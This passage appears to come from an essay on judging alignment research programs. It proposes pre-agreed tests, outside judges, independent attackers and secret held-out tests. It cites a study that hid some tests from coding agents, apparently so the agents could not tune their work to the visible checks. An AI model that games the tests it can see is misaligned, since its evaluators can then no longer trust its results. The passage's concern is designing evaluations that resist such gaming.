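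The review needs tests that both sides agree on before the work starts, and outside experts should decide whether the group has passed. ARC and learning mechanics researchers have already published problems that could serve as tests, and a formal methods team could let independent attackers choose the targets. An agent foundations group might list the examples that a new definition has to handle, and the reviewers could keep a few more of their own secret, much as Zhao and colleagues hid some tests from the coding agents.
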